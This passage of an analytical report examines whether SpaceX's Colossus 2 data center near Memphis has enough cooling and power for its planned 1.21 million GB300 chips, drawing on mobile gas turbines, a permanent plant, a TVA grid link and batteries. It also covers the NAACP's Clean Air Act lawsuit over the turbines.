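The true figure could be a little higher. SpaceX gave the third phase as "over" 400 MW, and Epoch AI used 400, which works out at only 1.82 kilowatts per GB300, less than Lenovo's rating for the rack alone. If every GB300 needs SpaceX's figure of 2 kilowatts plus 14 percent, the total rises to about 2.75 GW. The true figure could also be lower, because SpaceX defines its main capacity figure as the number of GPUs multiplied by their "all-in power draw". If "all-in" already covers the network and storage, Epoch AI has counted them twice, and the total falls to 2.4 GW.

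### What cooling adds

Liquid cooling removes most of the heat from a GB300 rack. Lenovo gives 118 kilowatts for liquid cooling and 18 for air. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the building.

Colossus 2 uses two kinds of equipment to release that heat outdoors. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with compressors that use a lot of electricity. A dry cooler uses fans to blow outdoor air over pipes of warm water. It uses much less power but cannot make the water colder than the outdoor air.

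Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by a ratio for the hottest conditions. It assumes a ratio of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other companies, including SpaceX, unless it has better evidence. Epoch AI cites an industry average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and notes that the ratio tends to be higher for air cooling than for evaporative cooling. But the average across the 99 data centers in its database is 1.3, and dry coolers should lower Colossus 2's ratio for much of the year. A range of 1.2 to 1.4 seems reasonable, with the upper end more likely on summer afternoons than in winter.

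| Stage | Chips | IT power | Facility power at 1.2 | Facility power at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 550,000 | 1.2 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.7 GW |
| With the first batch | 770,000 | 1.7 GW | 2.0 GW | 2.3 GW |
| With the November batch | 990,000 | 2.1 GW | 2.6 GW | 3.0 GW |
| With the December batch | 1,210,000 | 2.6 GW | 3.1 GW | 3.6 GW |

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, recorded before SpaceX went public, Musk said that multiplying a GB300's power consumption by the number of chips underestimates what a site needs. He said that cooling adds 40 percent in the worst hour of the worst day in Memphis, and that a site needs another 20 to 25 percent because some generators are always out for servicing. He estimated that every 110,000 GB300s need roughly 300 MW of generation, or about a gigawatt for 330,000. At those rates, 1.21 million chips would need 3.3 to 3.7 GW.

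Musk's total is close to the range in the table, but it should be higher because it includes spare generators and the table does not. It is also lower than his own percentages imply. Adding 40 percent to the 220 MW in SpaceX's filing already gives 308 MW, which leaves nothing for the network between the racks or for servicing. If both percentages apply in full to Epoch AI's IT power, each cluster needs at least 420 MW of generation and the whole site needs more than 4.5 GW. Perhaps Musk's percentages are worst cases that he doesn't expect to occur together.

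At full size, Colossus 2 could draw about 30 percent as much power as New York City does at its peak, which is 11 GW according to Epoch AI. Its average draw would be lower, since data centers in Epoch AI's database typically consume 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because chips sit idle or are down for maintenance. At that rate, Colossus 2 would average between 1.9 and 2.9 GW. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that Seattle averages about 1 GW.

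### Measuring a data center from above

These estimates rely on SpaceX and Musk for the number of chips. Outsiders without access to the racks can use satellite photos to count the cooling equipment outdoors. Fans and air conditioning are enough for an ordinary data center rack, which uses about 10 kilowatts, but a rack that uses more than ten times as much power needs large outdoor coolers.

Epoch AI identifies the type of cooler, then counts the units and their fans. It uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, based on a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then multiplies by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity. Part of that capacity removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides by a small overhead factor to get IT power.

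Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at a Google data center in Omaha. From these, the model gave 210.5 MW. The water flow through the towers, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

The cooling-based and chip-based estimates agree less closely at Colossus 2. Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in September 2025 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. Its chip-based formula gives 239 MW for the first cluster, so the chillers in the picture seem to provide about a sixth less cooling than the cluster needs. In June 2026 the cooling-based estimate was again lower, at 850 MW against 946 MW.

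Gaps of this size are normal for the method. Where Epoch AI had another value for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range may understate the model's error, since Epoch AI tuned the model on the same data. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a cooling estimate of 850 MW, that gives a range of about 610 to 1,190 MW. The method could therefore show in January that a site with 350 MW of cooling wasn't running a gigawatt of chips, but it can't distinguish four clusters from five with much confidence.

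Several things can throw the estimate off:

- **The type of cooler.** Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.
- **Equipment that isn't connected.** At Colossus 1, Epoch AI found in February 2026 that xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers. A chiller that is switched off but still in place looks much like a working one.
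- **Hired coolers.** A company can bring in mobile units for a few months, and they may arrive and leave between two good pictures.
- **The weather.** The same coolers can support more chips in January than in July.
- **Old pictures.** Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, according to Epoch AI, but the sharp ones needed to count fans are sporadic. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), still gave Colossus 2 its June figure of 946 MW, though by the end of that month Epoch AI had raised it to 1,246 MW.

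This work is hard to reproduce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the chiller count by Ontiveros and colleagues, sells its model to clients but doesn't make it public.

### Is there enough cooling for the plan?

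In August 2026, Epoch AI could see, or predict from building plans, only about half the cooling that 1.21 million chips would need. It expected SpaceX to finish the coolers under construction and add three more large arrays by late February 2027, bringing the total to about 1,390 MW. Even Epoch AI's forecast of 1,531 MW of IT power therefore required mobile coolers to make up the difference.

The full plan needs 2,600 MW. The missing 1,200 MW is equivalent to more than 700 air-cooled chillers like the 121 that Epoch AI counted in 2025.

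This doesn't prove that SpaceX will run short. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution picture was from 23 June, and its projection covered only the first three buildings. Gun Range and Spam will need their own coolers. Outsiders can look for the added equipment, because SpaceX can hardly hide that much of it.

The new chips are due between late September and the end of December, when the dry coolers work best and the chillers use less power. SpaceX could start the last batch with less cooling than it would need in August and add the rest of the cooling by summer.

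### Installed, powered and busy

SpaceX's main measure of capacity, "Nameplate Compute Draw," counts every chip in the racks, including those that are idle or don't have power yet. The company warns that it doesn't represent actual consumption or use.

The measure reached 1.0 GW on 31 March 2026. By SpaceX's figures for power per chip, Colossus 1 accounts for about 320 MW and the first two clusters at Colossus 2 for 430 MW. The remaining 250 MW would correspond to about 125,000 GB300s, which SpaceX had probably installed for its third phase, still unfinished at that date.

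The figure was 1.4 GW by the second-quarter report, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Colossus 1 and 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 together come to 1.41 GW. If SpaceX was still using the same measure, it had installed the fifth cluster by the summer. Epoch AI could confirm cooling and power for only four clusters, so a fifth would explain why Musk's September count was 110,000 chips higher than Epoch AI's.

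On the earnings call for that quarter, Musk said SpaceX would end the year above 2 GW. The first new batch would bring the total to about 1.85 GW, and the November batch would raise it to 2.3 GW. SpaceX can therefore meet the target without the December batch or evidence that any of the new chips are running.

A chip can draw full power without doing useful work. When thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange results, the site's demand can drop suddenly and then jump back, which strains generators. Nvidia describes a "burner" feature for its GB300 racks that keeps power draw up when the work stops, then lowers it gradually. The racks' power supplies also store some energy to smooth the swings.

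SpaceX might be able to keep every rack running even if it were short of power. Many jobs use less than a rack's maximum, and Nvidia offers software that reassigns the unused allowance to other racks while keeping the site within a fixed limit. SpaceX could also cap every chip's power, which would make them all run more slowly. With 2 GW of IT power, for example, it could run about 930,000 chips at full power. It could instead run all 1.21 million at an average of 1.65 kilowatts each, including their share of the network and storage, and Musk could truthfully say that every chip was online.

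## Where will the power come from, and is there enough?

Colossus 2 runs mainly on gas turbines that SpaceX operates in Southaven. SpaceX could have enough power for all 1.21 million chips at the end of December 2026, but only if every turbine in an unfinished power plant is running by then and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal utility, delivers the nearly one gigawatt that Musk expects. SpaceX hasn't published how many turbines are running at the plant, and TVA hasn't confirmed Musk's figure. Even if both happen, the full site would be roughly a gigawatt short by mid-July 2027, when the last of its temporary turbines must shut down.

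| Source | Power | Basis of the figure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines | 1,429 MW | State inventory of machines on site | In use, with shutdown deadlines through 14 July 2027 |
| Permanent gas plant | Up to 1,240 MW | Air permit | Under construction, number of turbines running unknown |
| Direct supply from TVA | Over 100 MW | Approval by TVA's board | Connected, amount delivered unknown |
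| The same TVA supply, according to Musk | Almost 1,000 MW | Musk's post on X | Not confirmed by TVA |
| City utility (MLGW) | Under 160 MW, shared with Colossus 1 | Supply reported in August | In use |
| Megapack batteries | No net power, 5.9 GWh of storage | Estimate by SemiAnalysis | Installation under way |

Only the mobile turbines and the city utility's supply were definitely delivering power before the autumn. The permit allows SpaceX to build 1,240 MW of capacity.

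### Why SpaceX makes its own power

The grid could not keep up with construction. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW) distributes TVA's power in the city. In August 2026 it was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and the Tulane Road campus combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Colossus 1 alone has about 340 MW of IT power. TVA's board approved a direct supply for Colossus 2 on 20 August, ten months after the first 110,000 chips there came online.

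Trailer-mounted turbines arrive much faster. Going by the dates in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), SpaceX added 31 of them at Southaven between 24 March and 9 May 2026, with an expected output of 882 MW. That is more than five times what MLGW was supplying to both Memphis campuses.

Waiting for power is also expensive. Merritt, the Tesla investor, valued 220,000 chips at a little over $15 billion. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them without power for a month wastes about $250 million. Paying more for electricity now can therefore be a better deal than waiting until next year for a cheaper supply.

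xAI could install turbines more easily across the state line in Mississippi. Memphis residents had objected to the company's earlier turbines, and in May 2025 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that the new project would have none in the city. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* points out that this was true, because xAI put them just over the border in Southaven. Mississippi let the company run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to a year without an air permit. The permit for the permanent plant took about seven months.

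SpaceX also presents its own generation as a public benefit. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told President Trump that xAI would develop 1.2 GW as the supercomputer's primary power source and would do the same for every additional data center. If xAI builds the power plant for a data center, the utility can't charge households for building it.

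The drawback is lower reliability. On a large grid, hundreds of power plants can make up for one that fails, but a data center with its own supply needs spare turbines, which is why Musk allows 20 to 25 percent for servicing.

### The mobile turbines

The state's order, dated 30 July 2026, is the best evidence of what is at Southaven. It lists the output, arrival date and shutdown deadline for each of the 69 mobile turbines of MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that runs the plant.

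| Type | Turbines | Expected output of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Electric TM2500 | 34 | 20 to 30 MW | 890 MW |
| Mitsubishi FT8 | 21 | 30 MW | 630 MW |
| Solar Titan 130 | 14 | 13 MW | 182 MW |
| All types | 69 | – | 1,702 MW |

These outputs assume an air temperature of 59°F. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. On a summer afternoon in Memphis, output therefore falls just when the cooling equipment needs the most electricity. In December, colder air increases output and reduces the need for cooling.

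xAI added turbines as it added chips. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the company brought 18 turbines to Southaven in August 2025 and, based on the dates in the order, had 27 by early January and 58 by 9 May. Regulators had counted 69 by July, more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged, according to Scientific American.

The inventory puts the fleet at 1,387 MW in mid-May, close to Cleanview's estimate of 1.3 GW, and at 1,432 MW in mid-June. Epoch AI's figure of 946 MW of IT power for June implies a site demand of 1.1 to 1.3 GW, so SpaceX had between 8 and 26 percent more generating capacity than it needed. That is about the reserve Musk recommends, or somewhat less.

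SpaceX had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, according to the Mississippi radio network SuperTalk. That matches the number with August deadlines, which together account for 273 MW. Another two, with a combined 50 MW, must stop by 17 December, and the 14 Titans must stop by 31 December. Colossus 2 will therefore lose up to 232 MW in the last two weeks of the year, when Musk hopes to switch on a batch of chips that needs about 600 MW, including cooling.

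SpaceX asked for extra time for 13 of the Titans because some permanent turbines were late. Seven of the 13 would otherwise have reached their one-year limit in August. Together they produce only 91 MW, about 6 percent of the remaining fleet. The company presumably had little power to spare if it needed an extension for so small a share.

Under the order, SpaceX also agreed to bring no more mobile turbines to the Southaven plant after 15 July 2026. That rules out the fastest way to get more power there, which SpaceX used to respond to a shortage in the spring.

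### The permanent plant

The permanent plant will have 41 turbines. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) gives its maximum output as 1,240 MW, which most reports round to 1.2 GW. The state's permit board approved construction in March 2026. It upheld the permit on 10 November after a two-day hearing, according to *SpaceX吉瓦级数据中心正式接入TVA电网 马斯克称将新增近1吉瓦供电* (2026), a story on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

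It is much less clear how much of the plant is running. In *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), SpaceXSI (a newer name for SpaceXAI) says the plant is under construction, but it names no suppliers, gives no delivery dates and doesn't say how many turbines have started. The order mentions only that supply problems have delayed "some" of the 41 turbines. The state let the Titans run until the end of December to cover the delay, so SpaceX may have expected the missing turbines by about then.

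The larger problem is that people count the plant's 1.2 GW twice. Morales, for example, treated it as power for the 660,000 new chips, but SpaceXSI says the plant will replace the mobile turbines, which it is removing "as we bring online permanent power". The plant can add to the turbines' power only while both are running, which the law allows until July 2027 at the latest.

After that, the site will have less gas power than it had in July 2026, because the permanent plant's 1,240 MW is about 460 MW less than the mobile fleet produced at its largest. Oladimeji (2026), writing for the data center directory Baxtel, reports that the plant will also supply "Colossus 3", apparently meaning Macroharder, which is already counted here as part of Colossus 2.

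### The TVA link

On 29 November 2026 Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt" and that this would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power. Half a megavolt is 500 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use to move large amounts of power over long distances.

The voltage makes the claim physically plausible, because a higher-voltage line delivers the same power with less current. A gigawatt at 500 kilovolts requires about 1,150 amperes in each of the line's three conductors. At a third of the voltage, the current would be three times as large, and the same wires would lose nine times as much energy as heat. However, the line's capacity doesn't entitle SpaceX to a gigawatt, and TVA also needs enough generation, and enough capacity in the rest of its network, to supply it.

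Voltgrid News was cautious about Musk's post because he had written "connecting" and TVA had not yet commented. Later that day, TVA posted that Colossus 2 was connected to its grid, and welcomed SpaceX as a customer. But Eastmoney reports that TVA did not confirm the gigawatt figure or say how much power it could deliver right away.

In August, TVA's board approved a load of "more than 100 MW" for MZX Tech, which is the only official figure. The actual load could be 150 MW or a gigawatt. The board didn't disclose the terms. TVA's Dan Pratt said that MZX Tech would buy power directly from TVA at a new rate for data centers, and that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers itself.

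The connection came 101 days after the board's approval, which is very fast for equipment of this kind. SpaceXAI probably started the work before the vote, or connected only part of the equipment in November and will add the rest later. If it connected only part, the gigawatt Musk cited may be the capacity of the finished link, and the supply in December could be much smaller.

Whether there is enough power also depends on whether TVA must supply it at all times. Utilities sometimes serve large customers on the condition that they cut their use when the grid is strained, such as on a very cold morning when many homes turn up electric heating. In its welcome post, TVA mentioned the site's large batteries and said the project would keep the grid reliable. That would be consistent with Colossus 2 switching to its batteries at such times, though TVA hasn't described such an arrangement.

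### What the batteries can do

SpaceX has installed one of the world's largest battery systems at Colossus 2. A satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 Megapacks, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*, and SpaceX and utility executives called the system the biggest battery in the country. By November, SemiAnalysis counted 1,377 Megapacks. Knuhtsen and colleagues, also of SemiAnalysis, put the storage being installed at 5.9 gigawatt-hours, or about 4.3 megawatt-hours per Megapack. At that size, the 720 seen in July would have stored about 3.1 gigawatt-hours.

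One use for the batteries is to absorb the sudden swings in demand when chips pause together during training. If a cluster drawing 239 MW drops to half, the generators are suddenly producing about 120 MW too much, the output of four large mobile turbines. Turbines can't cut their fuel that quickly, so the generators would speed up, and safety equipment might disconnect them. Batteries can store the surplus and return it when the chips resume.

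These swings involve very little energy. Absorbing 120 MW for five seconds takes less than 0.2 megawatt-hours of storage, a small fraction of what one Megapack holds. But a single Megapack can't charge that fast. If each needs four hours to fill, absorbing 120 MW requires more than 110 of them charging at once.

Batteries can also cover for a failed turbine. If a 30 MW turbine stops and a spare takes ten minutes to start, the batteries have to supply 5 megawatt-hours in the meantime. This lets SpaceX keep some spare turbines switched off instead of running them at low power all day.

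With enough storage, the site can also shift energy by several hours. It could charge the batteries at night, when the air is cool and the chips need less cooling, and use the energy in the afternoon. If Colossus 2 were 300 MW short for eight hours a day, it would need 2.4 gigawatt-hours from the batteries, well within their capacity. Recharging them over the other sixteen hours would take about 170 MW of surplus power, assuming a tenth of the energy is lost in charging and discharging.

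Batteries can't solve a continuous shortage, because they produce no electricity and return slightly less than they take in. The full 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries would cover a constant 300 MW gap for less than 20 hours, and the site would then have no surplus power to recharge them. If all other power failed, the batteries could run the full site of 1.21 million chips for less than two hours, and only if they can discharge that fast.

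The batteries change how to measure a shortage, because generation only has to match average demand over a day or so instead of the peak. At the typical average of 60 to 80 percent of capacity, Colossus 2 would need considerably less generation than its peak suggests. The batteries help most when the chips serve users, because people ask fewer questions at night. They help less during a long training run, which can keep demand close to the maximum for weeks.

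### The gap that SemiAnalysis projects

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis projected that Colossus 2 would be more than 300 MW short of power once the mobile turbines were gone. How serious this shortfall is depends mainly on how much power TVA delivers. If TVA delivers Musk's full gigawatt and the permanent plant is complete, the site will have about 2.2 GW, so a 300 MW gap would put demand at about 2.5 GW, enough for 840,000 to 980,000 chips. If TVA delivers only 100 MW, the same gap would put demand at about 1.6 GW, roughly what the 550,000 chips of September 2026 need.

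The 1.21 million chips in Musk's complete plan would need 3.1 to 3.6 GW including cooling, so Colossus 2 would be 0.9 to 1.4 GW short even with the full gigawatt from TVA. That shortfall is hard to reconcile with a gap of just over 300 MW unless SpaceX finds other power sources or runs the chips well below full power.

SemiAnalysis is nevertheless optimistic about SpaceX's wider plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues think the company could build about 13 GW of data centers in 2027, which they compare to all the capacity Google built between 1999 and 2026. They have identified more than 9 GW of that and see 3.6 GW under construction at several sites. Critics called an earlier 10 GW target impossible, but Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that construction since then has weakened that objection.

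Their own figures also show a shortage across the whole company, with a little over 8 GW of power under Musk's management against more than 9 GW of data centers. They explain that SpaceX builds so fast that its power supply is "often identified mid-flight", after construction has begun. Their optimism therefore depends on SpaceX continuing to find power that late.

SpaceX found 882 MW in less than seven weeks in the spring of 2026, which is good evidence that it can find more power. But it used mobile turbines, and it can no longer add those at Southaven. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceX's plan includes relocating mobile turbines. A turbine that has to leave Southaven could power another SpaceX site, such as the one under construction at Starbase in Texas. It would help Colossus 2 only if the company could install it on other land nearby and run a line to the data centers.

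SpaceX could also order more permanent turbines or ask TVA for more power, but both options are slower and need approval from others. SemiAnalysis's confidence is therefore easier to accept for the company as a whole, which can choose where to build next, than for Colossus 2, where the chips are already arriving.

### Supply against demand

The table below adds up the power sources at different dates. It assumes that SpaceX keeps each mobile turbine until its deadline and that every turbine works. It counts Musk's "almost a gigawatt" as a full gigawatt and leaves out MLGW's supply, which is small and shared with Colossus 1.

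| Date | Mobile turbines alone | With the complete permanent plant | With the plant and Musk's TVA figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2026 | 1.4 GW | 2.7 GW | 3.7 GW |
| 31 December 2026 | 1.4 GW | 2.6 GW | 3.6 GW |
| 1 January 2027 | 1.2 GW | 2.4 GW | 3.4 GW |
| 1 April 2027 | 1.0 GW | 2.2 GW | 3.2 GW |
| 9 May 2027 | 0.3 GW | 1.6 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 15 July 2027 | None | 1.2 GW | 2.2 GW |

The right-hand column is hypothetical for September because TVA didn't connect the site until late November. In September, the 550,000 chips needed 1.4 to 1.7 GW. The mobile turbines could just about run them if the site's cooling was efficient, but that left no power for new chips.

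Minihard's 220,000 chips would raise demand to between 2.0 and 2.3 GW. To run them all at full power in early October, before the TVA connection, SpaceX would have needed roughly 19 to 30 of the 41 permanent turbines. With fewer, it could still have switched the chips on, but only by limiting their power or leaving others idle.

The power available by New Year's Eve could vary widely. If none of the permanent turbines are running and TVA supplies only 100 MW, Colossus 2 will have about 1.5 GW, enough for 490,000 to 570,000 chips, which is roughly the number it had in September. With half of the permanent plant and half of Musk's gigawatt, it will have 2.5 GW, enough for 830,000 to 970,000 chips. To run all 1.21 million, it needs nearly everything on the list.

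Even the best case leaves little room for breakdowns. If SpaceX follows Musk's rule and keeps 20 to 25 percent more gas capacity than it uses, its 2.6 GW of turbines can reliably supply about 2.1 or 2.2 GW. A full gigawatt from TVA would raise this to 3.1 or 3.2 GW, just enough for the whole site in cool weather. The batteries and the grid could replace some of the spare turbines, but the grid can't serve as a backup if the site is already drawing all the power it can from it.

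Other forecasts are closer to the middle of this range. Epoch AI's August projection, made before the TVA connection, was equivalent to about 720,000 chips by late February 2027. Eastmoney reports that the new grid supply should help the site grow to 1.7 GW as two more buildings open. That is enough for about 790,000 chips if the figure means IT power, but only 560,000 to 660,000 if it includes cooling. Both forecasts are well below the 1.21 million chips in Musk's full plan.

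SpaceX will therefore probably be able to power some, but not all, of the 660,000 new chips at full speed by the end of the year. The most useful missing figure is the number of permanent turbines in operation, since each can power about 10,000 to 12,000 chips.

The supply then tightens in spring 2027, when SpaceX must shut down 882 MW of mobile turbines between late March and 8 May. It had added these turbines quickly a year earlier. The last mobile turbines will be gone by 15 July, in summer, when cooling needs the most power. With the complete permanent plant and Musk's gigawatt, Colossus 2 could then run between 740,000 and 870,000 chips at full power.

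A second gas plant is unlikely to be ready in time. The state took about seven months to approve the current one, so if SpaceX applied for another in December 2026 and the review took as long, it would get permission to start building in July 2027. To run every chip through that summer, SpaceX would more likely need a second gigawatt from TVA.

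## Could courts or regulators take the gas turbines away?

Mississippi has set a shutdown date for every mobile turbine in Southaven, and the last must stop by 14 July 2027. A federal judge could order them shut down sooner. On 30 October 2026 she rejected SpaceX's main argument for running them without air permits, but her ruling only lets a lawsuit against the company continue.

SpaceX also faces several smaller disputes in Southaven. Most involve the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), the state agency that regulates air and water pollution.

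| Dispute | Started by | What SpaceX could lose | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permits for the mobile turbines | NAACP, April 2026 | Use of the turbines, plus penalties | Judge refused to dismiss the case on 30 October |
| Permit for the permanent plant | Opponents of the plant | The 41 permanent turbines | State board upheld the permit on 10 November |
| Noise | Southaven residents, June 2026 | Probably money | Proposed class action |
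| Building without water permits | MDEQ, August 2026 | Up to $6.1 million, by SpaceX's estimate | Settlement talks |

### Does a turbine on a trailer need a permit?

The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution. Around Southaven, a gas plant counts as large if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that began the lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. To get the permit, the company must show through modeling that its plant won't push air pollution past federal limits. It must also install the best available pollution controls and allow public comment.

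MDEQ told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt. Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the agency considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. Rozier says the exemption depended on both conditions.

A year later, in its July 2026 order, MDEQ relaxed the second condition and let 13 turbines run past 12 months, three of them by up to five months. The others will each stop within a year, but the plant will have run on mobile turbines for almost two years because SpaceX kept adding more.

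The NAACP bases its case on how federal rules define a stationary turbine. Federal emission standards cover stationary turbines that burn fuel at a rate of at least 10 million British thermal units an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW of electricity. The smallest turbines at Southaven produce 13 MW. A turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself and isn't intended to be moved while it works, but it may be "mounted on a vehicle for portability." The NAACP argues that any turbine covered by these standards is a stationary source, so a plant this large needs a permit.

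MDEQ relied on a federal exemption for portable "nonroad engines". The NAACP's lawyers say that exemption is meant for much smaller generators. In Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026), they say each Southaven turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long.

The wording of the federal definition favors the NAACP. MDEQ called the turbines mobile because they are on trailers, but the definition directly addresses machines mounted on vehicles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) apparently agrees with the NAACP. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* mentions an EPA ruling that such turbines need permits before they run. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, so it isn't a neutral source.

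xAI has a better argument in its reliance on the state regulator, which had approved the turbines in writing. But a state agency may not have the power to waive a federal requirement. According to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*, the NAACP claims that MDEQ had no authority to exempt the turbines at all.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), the NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech 60 days later, on 14 April. The complaint covered the 27 turbines xAI had installed by December 2025.

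SpaceX kept adding turbines after that, and by May the plant had at least 46, according to Rozier. On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. Earthjustice's lawyers accused the company of expanding the plant instead of dealing with the violations, in *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile and that the NAACP had no right to sue on its members' behalf. It also called citizen suits of this kind unconstitutional, on the ground that only the executive branch can enforce federal law. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports a further argument, that states have "primary responsibility" for carrying out federal air standards.

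The US Justice Department sided with xAI on 15 June, three days after SpaceX's shares began trading. It asked to join the case and end it, arguing that the executive branch decides how to enforce federal law and that the lawsuit threatened national security. In a sworn statement supporting the department, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military had used a government version of Grok in recent attacks on Iran and would suffer if xAI could not keep improving the model. He also said that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, according to Gaffney's *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*.

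Stanley's statement is a reason not to cut off power to all of Colossus 2 at once, but it doesn't show that the military needs every turbine. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, so a judge could stop many of the turbines and still leave enough power for the Pentagon's use of Grok. It would be harder for xAI to protect the power it needs to train the next version.

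By September, Judge Debra Brown had still not issued a written decision on the Justice Department's request. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed on 18 September. It also asked the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, to pause the case. xAI backed the request for a pause in a 12 October brief, described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company wrote that under an injunction Grok "would effectively cease to function" and xAI would lose billions of dollars. It added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The Fifth Circuit refused to pause the case.

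Brown ruled on the Justice Department's request on 19 October, deciding that the head of the EPA may join the lawsuit but that the Clean Air Act doesn't let the government end it against the NAACP's wishes. She gave the government until 23 October to file a formal claim if it wanted to take part. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that by 24 October the Justice Department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit. Brown had just ruled on much the same question. The government may mainly want a decision that it can appeal, since she found its September appeal premature.

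On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her three reasons. She found that the NAACP has the right to sue under the Clean Air Act, that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She reasoned that people who bring such suits act in their own name over harm to themselves, so they don't take over the government's power to enforce the law.

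Brown accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, according to Stan, but said the court wasn't bound by it. The notice could still help xAI later, because judges must consider a company's good faith when they set penalties under the Clean Air Act.

Brown has not decided that xAI broke the law, because a judge rules on a motion to dismiss before either side has proved its facts. But xAI has lost its main legal defense in her court, and it may not have a much better one on the facts. In a July brief described in MLex's *NAACP pushes for injunction against xAI's use of gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), the NAACP argued that xAI had not seriously challenged its account of how much the plant pollutes or the lack of a permit. If so, the rest of the case will be mostly about remedies. News reports on the October ruling mention no decision on the injunction and no trial date.

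### What do the turbines emit?

The NAACP alleges that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the plant the largest industrial source of these gases in the Memphis area. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog. Earthjustice alleges that the turbines could also emit up to 180 tons of fine particles, 500 tons of carbon monoxide and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

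These figures are estimates of the turbines' potential emissions, not measurements. Potential emissions are normally calculated as if a plant ran at full output all year, but SpaceX has to keep some turbines in reserve. Even so, the estimate for nitrogen oxides is almost seven times the 250-ton threshold for a permit. At 63 tons each, four turbines would exceed it.

Later allegations are much higher, at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The larger fleet is enough to explain the increase in nitrogen oxides. The original figure of 1,700 tons was for turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. At the same rate per megawatt, the 1,702 MW on site in July would emit about 5,800 tons.

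xAI argued in its October brief that the Southaven and Memphis area meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It added that monitoring data and expert modeling show the turbines haven't caused violations and won't. Bot Mutiny's account of the brief includes no readings, so outsiders can't check this from the report.

The NAACP agrees that DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, officially meets the standards. The plant may still need a permit, because the requirement depends on how much a plant could emit. The county's status is also weak evidence about the air close to the turbines, because regulators judge a whole area, partly on readings taken before most of the turbines arrived. The nearest homes are half a mile away from the turbines.

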